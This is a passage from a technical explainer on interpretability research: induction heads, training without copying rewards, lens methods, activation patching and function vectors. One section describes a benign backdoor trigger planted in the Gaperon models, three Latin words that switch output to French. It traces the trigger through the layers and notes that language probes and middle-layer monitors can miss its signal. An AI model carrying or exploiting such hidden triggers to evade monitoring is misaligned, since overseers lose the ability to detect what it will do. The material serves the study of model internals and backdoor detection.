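In the earlier sequence A B C A, if a head learns a weight near 0, the key at B is almost the same as the original key at A. A query for A will then match at B. The smearing affects only the keys, so the head still copies B once it attends there, and a single layer can do what normally takes two.

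With this modification, one-layer models showed the abrupt rise in token-loss difference that they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. Both results would be expected if the rise depends on induction heads, and they are hard to explain as a coincidence of timing.

The one-layer result also counts against the common-cause explanation, at least for small models. A model with one attention layer cannot combine heads across layers, yet it improved in the same way. But the researchers trained only one- and two-layer models with smeared keys. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in token-loss difference, and accept that larger models might also have other mechanisms.

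### Removing the heads

The third argument comes from ablation, which the researchers consider their strongest evidence where it is available. They removed heads one at a time from the small models and measured how each removal changed the token-loss difference. In models without MLPs, almost all of this difference depended on induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training.

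Removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from repetition in the context. If an ablation damages the first method, the second can contribute more. Predictions early in the text then worsen more than later ones, so the token-loss difference grows even though the model is worse overall.

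The results for small models with MLPs are harder to interpret. A head may matter because an MLP uses its output, so the effect of removing it is a less reliable measure of the head's own contribution. Removing an important head can also have little effect if another head does the same job. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head had the opposite effect from removing the others, which the researchers could not explain.

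The evidence for the larger models doesn't include ablations. The compute needed to test every head grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes longer. A full set of ablations for a model a thousand times larger takes about 10,000 times as much compute.

### From small models to large ones

The other three arguments are meant to extend the conclusion to models for which direct tests were not available. One cites induction heads that do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 that also helped to translate. When a sentence was given in English, then in French and German, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that matched the next word of the translation. It did not always raise the probability of the right word directly, and its copying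 score was only 0.20. The researchers guess that later layers process its output further.

Another head, with a prefix-matching score of 0.94, followed an invented classification. Each line of the prompt named a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, and ended with a number for that combination. "March snake" was labelled 0 and "blue pear" 3. When the model had to supply a label, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines in the right category. With four categories, a head that ignored the pattern would have put about 25% of its attention there. These examples show that the same head can do both literal and more abstract matching, but a few selected heads can't show how common this is.

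The fifth argument is based on the mechanism of induction heads, which should help more at later tokens because there are more earlier passages for them to match. In two-layer models without MLPs, the only other explanation the researchers could see for the large improvement at later tokens was simpler copying heads, but one-layer models also have those and do not show the large improvement.

Finally, small and large models looked alike in every measurement the researchers could make on both. If large models used a different mechanism, one might expect some sign of the model size at which it takes over. But larger models have many more heads, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that these might form other useful combinations during the same period of training. Together, these could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

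The researchers graded each argument for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
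| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | No evidence |
| The heads also do abstract matching | No evidence | No evidence | Plausibility only |
| The mechanism should help | Weak, mechanistic | No evidence | No evidence |
| Small and large models look alike | Not applicable | Not applicable | Analogy only |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

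They rated the evidence for a weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something, as strong and causal in both kinds of small model and as medium in large models. These ratings support a causal conclusion only for models with at most six layers, although the paper's title and fame can suggest a general result about language models.

### Why the change is sudden

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, so it is not obvious why induction heads appear so abruptly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using two-layer models without MLPs. Each training sequence had two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image showing one of the same characters. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model could not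 memorise them and had to use the context.

At first the models learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave them 50% accuracy. Their accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues suspected that the delay came from several parts that are useless without each other. They illustrate the idea with a small mathematical model, which is easiest to follow with three ordinary numbers. Suppose that a system outputs the product $abc$, the correct output is 1, and the loss is

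$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$$

Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as high. Improving $a$ barely helps while $b$ and $c$ are small, and the same is true of the other two. All three therefore grow slowly at first, but each one's growth speeds up the others until the loss suddenly drops. With $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1, $a$ approaches its target along a smooth exponential curve without this delay.

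To test whether induction heads form in this way, the researchers used a technique they call clamping. They forced some parts of the circuit to behave as in a finished induction circuit from the first training step, and let the model learn the rest. If the remaining part still showed a plateau and a sudden drop, it probably contained more than one interacting component. They kept only one head in the second layer for these tests.

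| Parts already working at the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| The previous-token head's attention | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | A plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying of the label | A short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | A nearly smooth decline |
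| The previous-token head and matching | A smooth exponential decline |

The results point to three components: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching of query to key, and its copying of the label. Earlier work focused on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy.

The experiment shows that the loss can drop only when all three components have developed far enough to be useful together, not that they form in a fixed order. Their relative difficulty depends on the data. When the researchers increased the number of different characters, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. Increasing the number of labels slowed only copying. Both changes delayed the abrupt improvement.

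This account helps explain the sudden change, but it also weakens one reason for linking that change to everything else the model learns. Several mechanisms could depend on the same previous-token head and become useful around the same time. We can't tell from this task whether they do, because the model can solve it only by finding and copying a label, while ordinary text offers many other ways to reduce the loss.

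Singh and colleagues' results also call for care with ablations, because removing one head at a time can make every head look unimportant. Removing any one second-layer head except the strongest had almost no effect on accuracy, and removing the strongest lowered it by only about 1 percentage point. Yet the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and so did all the others together. When the researchers trained models with only one second-layer head, each of the eight could learn the task, although more slowly than the full set, so the extra heads sped up training but weren't necessary for the final performance.

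### Training a model without rewarding repetition

In ordinary training, induction heads and in-context learning develop together, which makes it hard to tell whether one depends on the other. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to separate them by removing the reward for copying. They call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

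The method leaves the text unchanged but ignores the model's loss at certain tokens. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the ignored positions are

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : \text{there is an } i \text{ with } 1 < i < j \text{ and } (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \,\}$$

A token does not count if it and the token before it have already occurred together. If a text contains "red fox" twice, the second "fox" does not count, because an induction head could have predicted it. The word stays in the model's input, so the model can still use it to predict what comes next. A repeated word still counts if the word before it is different.

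This rule removes the reward for induction and also penalises it. If the text later says "red car", then "car" counts towards the loss, and a model that copied "fox" is penalised. The method ignores any position where the next token has already followed the current token earlier in the text, so copying an earlier continuation is always wrong where the loss applies, and the model has a reason to avoid it.

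Şahin and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, starting both from the same random weights. They trained one, which they call "vanilla", in the ordinary way. They trained the other with HAPAX, which left out the loss on 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%).

To test copying, the researchers showed the models 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last, and checked whether the models predicted the missing one. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the vanilla model's. The HAPAX model also did much worse at tasks whose answer appears in the question. For example, when asked to choose the first of three words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the vanilla model.

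Ignoring almost a third of the tokens might have impaired copying simply by leaving the model less to learn from. As a control, the researchers trained a third model that ignored the same number of tokens in each text, chosen at random. They trained it for only 5,000 of the 19,900 steps. At that point, the vanilla model completed 93.7% of the random sequences correctly, the control model 93.5%, and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The HAPAX model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens it ignored, rather than how many.

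The researchers had first tried more direct methods, which failed. In one, they penalised the attention pattern of an induction head. The prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. In another, they reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3, and a model with 160 million parameters formed about three times as many high-scoring heads as usual. Training kept producing copying as long as it reduced the loss. *Patterning* (2026), which Şahin and colleagues cite as concurrent work, also changes how much individual tokens count, and it reports speeding up, delaying or preventing induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters.

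### Few-shot tasks when copying is weak

The main test used 34 tasks that the model has to answer from its own knowledge, such as naming a country's capital, putting a verb into the past tense or translating a word. With five examples in each prompt, accuracy averaged 20.6% for the vanilla model and 19.5% for the HAPAX model. Few-shot accuracy barely fell, despite the large fall in copying.

But some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance, and a model could score well by repeating a label. Şahin and colleagues reran the tests with examples that never contained the correct answer. The vanilla model's score fell to 15.1%, and the HAPAX model's rose to 22.1%.

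| Type of task | Number of tasks | Vanilla, usual examples | HAPAX, usual examples | Vanilla, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling | 8 | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings | 4 | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Factual knowledge | 11 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation | 8 | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying or answering from longer texts | 3 | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
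| All | 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The last two columns do not show that HAPAX makes models better at in-context learning. In a few-shot prompt, every answer usually follows the same punctuation, so repeating an earlier answer would repeat a pair of tokens, which HAPAX trains a model to avoid. Avoiding repetition helps when the correct answer is kept out of the examples, just as copying helps with the usual examples.

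The effect can be large, as in sentiment classification. With the usual examples, the vanilla model scored 64.6% and the HAPAX model 17.4%. When the correct label never appeared in the examples, the vanilla model scored 2.7% and the HAPAX model 36.8%. Both comparisons depend heavily on whether the models tend to repeat a label, so they don't reveal much about how well the models judge sentiment.

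The translation tasks and the tasks on word forms and meanings provide a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely recur and the two tests give nearly identical results. The HAPAX model did better on both groups of tasks. Its largest advantage among the word tasks was in forming the past tense, where it scored 78.2% and the other model scored 55.3%. Both models did poorly on many tasks, such as antonyms, where they scored 2.2% and 0.7%. The results show that HAPAX preserved the limited abilities of a 1-billion-parameter model, but not whether more demanding uses of context would survive.

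Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task and are discussed later, also formed in the HAPAX model. Its few-shot accuracy depended on them.

### What the jump in token-loss difference measures

The HAPAX model never showed the sudden rise in token-loss difference. In two additional pairs of training runs, the vanilla models' difference peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42. At roughly 2.1 million tokens per step, the peak came after about 3.4 billion tokens, within the window that Olsson and colleagues identified. The HAPAX models' difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then fell below it, meaning that they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. This is unsurprising because repetition becomes more common later in a text, and these models had learned to avoid it.

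Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden rise disappeared from the vanilla model too, and the difference between the two models was no longer statistically significant. Both models gradually learned to use a longer context, for reasons other than exact repetition.

The original jump therefore mostly reflects a model learning to copy repeated text. Almost a third of all tokens can be predicted this way, which explains why learning to copy produced a bump in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues were right that induction heads drive the jump, and HAPAX supports this. But their broader conclusion about in-context learning doesn't follow, because a model can miss the jump entirely and still learn tasks from examples.

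The timing of few-shot learning agrees with this. When the answer was not among the examples, both kinds of model in the additional runs stayed below 3% accuracy until step 3,000 and then improved together. The vanilla models had changed abruptly well before that. If few-shot learning required this change, the HAPAX models should have improved later or not at all.

### The induction heads that remained

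HAPAX weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the vanilla model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training. Only one did in the HAPAX model, and it developed gradually, over about 1,800 steps. Many other heads with relatively high scores did not copy the token they attended to. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads lowered that token's probability, compared with two in the vanilla model.

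Still, the HAPAX model retained about a third of the vanilla model's accuracy on random sequences. Its remaining induction heads may have helped with the few-shot tasks, perhaps through the approximate matching that Olsson and colleagues described. The experiment shows that few-shot learning can develop without many strong induction heads and without an abrupt change, but not that it would develop with no induction heads at all.

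Some of the remaining heads may be a by-product of other things the model learns. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the fragments of a word, so they remain useful under HAPAX. The researchers took a partly trained model with a strong previous-token head and inserted the output of that head's layer into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. This small increase suggests that some heads have a slight tendency towards induction before training, once an earlier layer supplies the right information.

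A stricter version of the method also ignored tokens that resembled an earlier pair, such as the same word with and without a space before it. This reduced accuracy on random sequences by 89%. Few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9% with the usual examples and 12.8% with the answer kept out, below the vanilla model in both cases. This drop may not mean that few-shot learning needs induction, because the stricter rule ignored 52.5% of the tokens, many of which had nothing to do with copying, and the researchers did not train a control model that ignored as many at random. Accuracy on translation also rose from 4.3% to 7.9%, and accuracy on capitals barely changed, which would be surprising if few-shot learning generally depended on induction.

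The detailed results come from one random seed, meaning one set of starting weights and one order of training data for each method. Their margins of error reflect the number of test questions, not variation between training runs. The two additional pairs of runs showed the same general pattern, although they used different hardware and numerical precision. So did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where accuracy was 23.0% for the vanilla model and 25.2% for the HAPAX model with the usual examples. These repetitions make it unlikely that the main result was an accident of one run, but they cover a narrow range of model sizes.

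HAPAX also changed how the model used its previous-token heads. Ablating the two strongest brought the vanilla model's accuracy close to zero, whereas the HAPAX model's accuracy declined more gradually as the researchers removed more of these heads. Şahin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the HAPAX model spreads the work across more components. Few-shot learning in an ordinary model may therefore rely on part of the induction circuit even where it does not rely on copying. This is close to a hypothesis that Olsson and colleagues had considered, that induction heads and other uses of context share a common cause, an early development that makes both possible.

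## Tracing the effect of context through the residual stream

Researchers can trace how a particular word in the prompt affects the answer by working back from the answer to the components that produced it, decoding the residual stream at intermediate layers, or changing the stream at one point and checking whether the answer changes. Preventing induction heads from forming can show whether a model depends on them, but not how that word affects the answer.

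### Dividing an answer among components

Direct logit attribution breaks a logit down into one number per component. Researchers usually apply it to the difference between two logits, such as those of the right and wrong labels, so that anything that raises both equally cancels out.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models lists of sentences with invented labels, for example "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints, followed by a new sentence to label. With twelve examples, the model Qwen3-4B preferred the right label by 0.68 nats on average, which makes it about twice as probable as the wrong one. That preference breaks down as follows:

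| Component | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|
| Attention in layers 30–35 | +0.66 |
| Attention in layers 21–29 | +0.14 |
| Late MLPs | −0.11 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | −0.01 |
| Total | +0.68 |

The table credits each contribution to the last component that wrote it, so it understates the role of layers 21–29. These layers contain most of the heads that find the matching examples and retrieve their labels. Heads in the last six layers then use the retrieved labels. A single number can also hide large contributions that cancel. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), a final layer added 0.7 logits in total, although the part of its output related to verifying and checking added 3.5.

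Layer normalisation causes a further problem, because removing one component also rescales the rest. For a given input, the normalisation divides every contribution by the same number, so the contributions still add up to the right total. But that number depends on the size of the whole final vector, and removing a component changes that size.

Suppose that the final vector has two dimensions, and that the model divides it by its length and uses the first coordinate as the answer's score. Component A writes (3, 0), B writes (1, 0) and C writes (0, 3). The total is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. Direct logit attribution assigns 0.6 to A, 0.2 to B and 0 to C. Without A, the vector would be (1, 3), with length 3.16, and the score would be 0.32. Removing A lowers the score by 0.48, less than the 0.6 assigned to it. Removing C would raise the score to 1, even though C was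 assigned 0.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's credited contribution with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalised again. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect. It was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation.

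### Decoding the stream before the last layer

The logit lens applies the model's final steps to the residual stream at an earlier layer:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(x^{\ell})\right)$$

Decoding the residual stream at layer $\ell$ includes everything added up to that layer and leaves out whatever later layers would add. The result is a list of tokens with the probabilities the model would give them if it stopped at that layer. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the vector at "Tower" in layer 20 gives "France" as the top token and "Paris" as the third.

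The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent a token in the same direction as the last layer does. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this often fails. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token instead of a plausible next token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over many texts, its predictions diverged from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same kind of measure.

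There are two likely causes. Later layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, so leaving it out gives the unembedding an unusual input. The directions in which the stream varies also change gradually from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_{\ell}(x^{\ell}) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell x^{\ell} + b_\ell)$$

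They trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, without changing the model. The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted the next token better. When they removed from the model's vectors the directions that most affected the lens, the model's output also tended to change substantially. This suggests that the lens uses some of the same information as the model.

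However, the developers of the newer Jacobian lens argue that the tuned lens's training goal makes it tend to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer early, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports. In a model completing a phrase that began with "best of times", *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found signs of the answer "worst" only in layers 9–11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens. The tuned lens may have revealed an early step that the logit lens missed, but because it is trained to predict the final answer, it could also show "worst" wherever that answer is predictable. A component in layer 5 decoded to "opposite", an intermediate idea rather than the answer, which favours the first explanation.

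The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an intermediate vector would change the output, averaged over many prompts and positions. Barez and colleagues note that it is most informative in the middle of the network, about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly repeat the output.

Like a probe, a lens does not show which information the model uses. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and Lincroft and colleagues point out that information the model depends on may never appear among the top tokens.

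### Patching one layer and position at a time

Activation patching can test whether the model depends on the information at a particular point. To trace how "Colosseum" leads to "Rome", a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted one that differs only in the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in". The two should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. This may take some searching, since one Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens.
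2. Run the clean prompt and save the residual stream at every layer and position.
3. Run the corrupted prompt and record its output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered stream.
5. Repeat for every layer and position, and plot the results as a map.

To make the results comparable, researchers convert them to a normalised score. If $D$ is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", the recovery is

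$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

For example, if the value is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, patching recovers 6/8, or 75%, of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs.

Parts of the map are known in advance. Restoring all the landmark's tokens before the first layer must give 100%, because the prompts are then identical. Restoring the last position after the final layer must also give 100%, because the prediction comes from that vector alone. The map is informative about where, between these two points, recovery moves from the landmark to the last position. Similarly, Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the prompt and found that patching the information that later positions read from the label tokens, at every layer, reproduced the effect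 of the swap exactly. They treat this only as a check on their code, since it would happen in any transformer.

After locating a change on the map, researchers can patch individual heads or MLPs, and then the connections between them. Gao and Gao changed the class of an example, which lowered the preference for the right label by 1.80 nats. Copying the outputs of twenty heads from the changed prompt into the original reproduced 1.08 nats of that drop. When they repeated the test with the inputs to attention in the last six layers held at their original values, the effect fell to 0.81. Also holding the MLP inputs in those layers reduced it to 0.39. In this test, about a quarter of the effect went through late attention heads, 40% through late MLPs, and the rest directly to the output. Patching can also use function vectors to transfer a task learned from examples, or move activations between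 prompts that request different operations.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to score a patch by the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer, because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can also improve when a patch damages the model. The corrupted model gives "Paris" a much higher logit than "Rome", so a patch that makes every answer less certain lowers the logit of "Paris" and appears to bring back "Rome". Checking the two logits separately reveals when this has happened.

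### Restoring and corrupting

Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run and inserting corrupted ones into a clean run can give very different results, depending on how components combine. Suppose that the answer depends on components A and B:

| How A and B work together | Restoring only A | Corrupting only A |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | No recovery | The model loses the answer |
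| Either one is enough | Full recovery | No change |

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the first row with an invented mechanism for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word prevents this prediction. When the researcher restores one part at a time, only restoring the neuron recovers the prediction, because the neuron's saved output already reflects the earlier steps. Recovering a prediction by restoring a late component therefore doesn't show that the earlier ones are unimportant.

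### Backups and counterweights

With backup heads, either component is enough. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to measure how much later components compensate for an ablated head. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that this compensation makes direct contributions and the effects of ablation much less closely related than expected.

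Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads, since they may do little while the main heads work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by single ablations put a backup head above a non-backup head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were ablated raised this to 94%.

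*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that other components often oppose the main one even in the intact model, so some apparent repair may not involve a backup. If one head adds 5 to a logit and another responds by subtracting 3, ablating the first removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 2. No component has taken over the first head's job, even though it looks as if something has supplied the missing 3.

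Components that work against the answer can also make an incomplete explanation seem better than it is. In Gao and Gao's experiment, 24 heads mainly lowered the probability of the most recent label. Ablating them raised the preference for the right label by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. Later, they selected 189 heads of various kinds and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the last position. On one set of prompts, the preference for the right label rose from 0.55 nats in the intact model to 0.89. A score above 100% may mean that the explanation omits these opposing components.

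### A trigger that switches a model to French

Planted triggers are a useful test of these methods because researchers know exactly which words cause the change. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English–French models, included a harmless trigger in the training data. When three particular Latin words follow an English text, the model continues in French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter version.

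The average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones had a median of +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. When the nine tokens that make up the three trigger words were put in random order, the median was −0.5. The order of the whole words mattered less. Five of the six possible orders triggered French at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. The model therefore seems to recognise the words separately before combining them.

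For the corrupted run, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the trigger tokens with random noise. They then restored the clean vector at the last position, one layer at a time. Restoring it at layer 3 recovered 1% of the signal. Recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5, and by layer 7 most of the signal was recovered. In these layers, attention from the last position concentrated on the later trigger tokens. The largest effect of any single head was about 3%, and the top ten heads together accounted for 20–25%. With scrambled tokens, no head had a noticeable effect.

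The exact layers depend on the type of corruption. Noise sometimes made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code instead of English, so the researchers also tried replacing the trigger tokens with common words such as "the" and "of". The results of the two methods agreed within about 3 percentage points from layer 7 onward. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position's vector recovered 47% of the effect with common words, compared with 1% with noise.

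The researchers also ran the test in reverse, keeping the trigger intact and replacing the vector at the last position with a corrupted one at a single layer. This removed about 95% or more of the preference for French at every layer they tested. That is almost inevitable in the last layers, because the prediction comes from that vector. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later heads could still have read the trigger from its earlier tokens and restored the preference, but did not.

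From layer 28 onward, corrupting the first eight trigger tokens had almost no effect, but corrupting the ninth, in the last position, removed the preference for French. However, when the researchers blocked attention to the trigger tokens from a given layer onward, the effect weakened gradually as they moved the starting point back to layer 17. Attention in that layer also had a recovery score of 22%, though this varied greatly between prompts. Some useful information may therefore still move after layer 7, and the researchers could not determine what layer 17 does.

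### A signal the language probes miss

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the model represents the text as French once it has detected the trigger. They trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes correctly classified ordinary French at every layer. After the trigger, however, they classified the vector as English through most of the middle and later layers, especially layers 17–26, and as French only at the end. Yet corrupting the same vector in those layers stopped the switch to French. The vector therefore carried a signal that was necessary for the French output, but in a form the probes could not detect.

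The final layer's MLP did most of the conversion into French. Restoring its output alone gave 62% recovery. Only normalisation and unembedding follow this MLP, so the test measures how much it directly contributes to the preference for French in the logits. The earlier tests show where the information behind that preference comes from.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that normally separates French from English in the model. The evidence for this claim is weaker. They calculated the normal direction from 30 pairs of translated sentences, and the pairs gave a consistent direction only in layers 0–5. In the layers where the signal is hidden, there was no stable French direction to compare it with. The probes were also trained on only 30 pairs, although each vector has 4,096 dimensions, so they may have missed some of the ways the model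 represents French.

Whatever the geometry, a monitor that looks for signs of French in the middle layers could miss this trigger. Corrupting the last position would stop it, but the researchers found that this could also make the output nonsensical, so it is not a targeted fix.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the trigger also uses components the model already has for choosing a language. The study compared real triggers with fake ones made of Latin words with the same number of tokens. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues patched one head at a time to find the ten that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the effect of preceding text in French or German. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two lists shared about three to six heads, far more than chance would predict. The trigger's information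 formed 7.5–25% of the way through the network, or roughly layers 2–8 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

However, ablating the shared heads clearly impaired German but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think French may be a default for Gaperon because it was trained on so much French. They found important shared heads for French in two later layers, 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues found no comparably prominent effect of attention there. The two studies used different corrupted prompts and scores, which might explain the disagreement.

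### Finding induction without choosing heads

The trigger studies start with a known change to the prompt. *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024) uses a more general method that doesn't require a second prompt or a list of suspected heads. Luick repeated a sequence of 64 random tokens, shortened one token's initial vector by 5%, and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position and layer.

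If the model uses induction, altering B in the earlier sequence A B C A should affect the second A, where the model copies B as its prediction. The second A comes two positions after B, one less than the length of the repeated block A B C. With blocks of 64 tokens, induction should therefore produce a strong response 63 positions after the altered token. A response after 64 positions would instead mean that the change had reached the second copy of the altered token.

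Luick found both patterns in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In the early layers the response was strongest after 64 positions, and between about layers 15 and 20 of 26 the peak moved to 63. In GPT-2 XL the peak made the same shift smoothly between about layers 15 and 30 of 48. In Llama-3.2-3B it moved back and forth several times before settling at 63. The models seem to match identical tokens first and then connect a token to what followed it earlier in the text, as in the two-layer circuit, but over many layers. In Gemma, attention blocks and MLPs contributed almost equally to the final response, so a search limited to attention heads could miss much of what produces it.

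The shape of the response stayed nearly the same when Luick varied the size of the change, so the peak is probably not an artefact of one setting. For changes below about 10%, doubling the change doubled the response. The response was also nearly at right angles to the original vector, and Luick suggests that induction may occupy a separate part of the residual stream. The angle is weak evidence for this, because unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles.

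The method measures changes in activations, not in the model's predictions. A peak at 63 shows that information about B has reached the position where the model should predict it, but does not show that the model makes B more probable or which heads carried the information. Luick used only random sequences, so the results also do not show how strongly the same pattern appears in ordinary text, where a word can affect later positions in many other ways.

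## Which heads carry a task learned from examples

A prompt that lists countries with their capitals can get a model to name the capital of a country that isn't on the list. The model can't copy this answer from the prompt. Only attention heads move information between positions, so some of them must carry information about the task from the examples to the last position. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found such heads in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In the smallest, GPT-J, they combined the outputs of ten of its 448 heads into a "function vector" that often makes the model perform a task without any examples. Later researchers call these heads function-vector heads.

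### Extracting a function vector

Todd and colleagues first averaged the full residual-stream vector at the last position of many prompts with examples of antonyms, then added the average to the stream for a prompt that contained only a new word. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The stream evidently contains information about the task, but the average also includes much unrelated information, so they looked for the heads that supply the useful part.

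For the task of naming capitals, the procedure in GPT-J is as follows:

1. Write 100 prompts, each with ten countries and their capitals followed by an eleventh country. Use only prompts that the model completes correctly.
2. For each head, average its output at the last position over these prompts. The countries differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mainly keeps what the prompts have in common.
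3. Write more prompts of the same kind, but shuffle the capitals, so that France might come with Lima and Peru with Tokyo.
4. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output at the last position with its average from step 2, and measure how much the probability of the right capital rises.
5. Repeat this for every head, on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, and rank the heads by their average effect.
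6. Take the ten highest-ranked heads and add up their averages for the capitals task. The sum is the function vector.
7. Give the model a country without any examples, and add the function vector to the residual stream at the last position in layer 9 of 28.

Write $a_h(p)$ for the output of head $h$ at the last position of prompt $p$, and $P_t$ for the ordinary prompts for task $t$. Step 2 computes

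$$\bar{a}_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

For a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with the right answer $y$, the effect in step 4 is

$$\Pr(y \mid \tilde{p};\ a_h \text{ replaced by } \bar{a}_h^{\,t}) - \Pr(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

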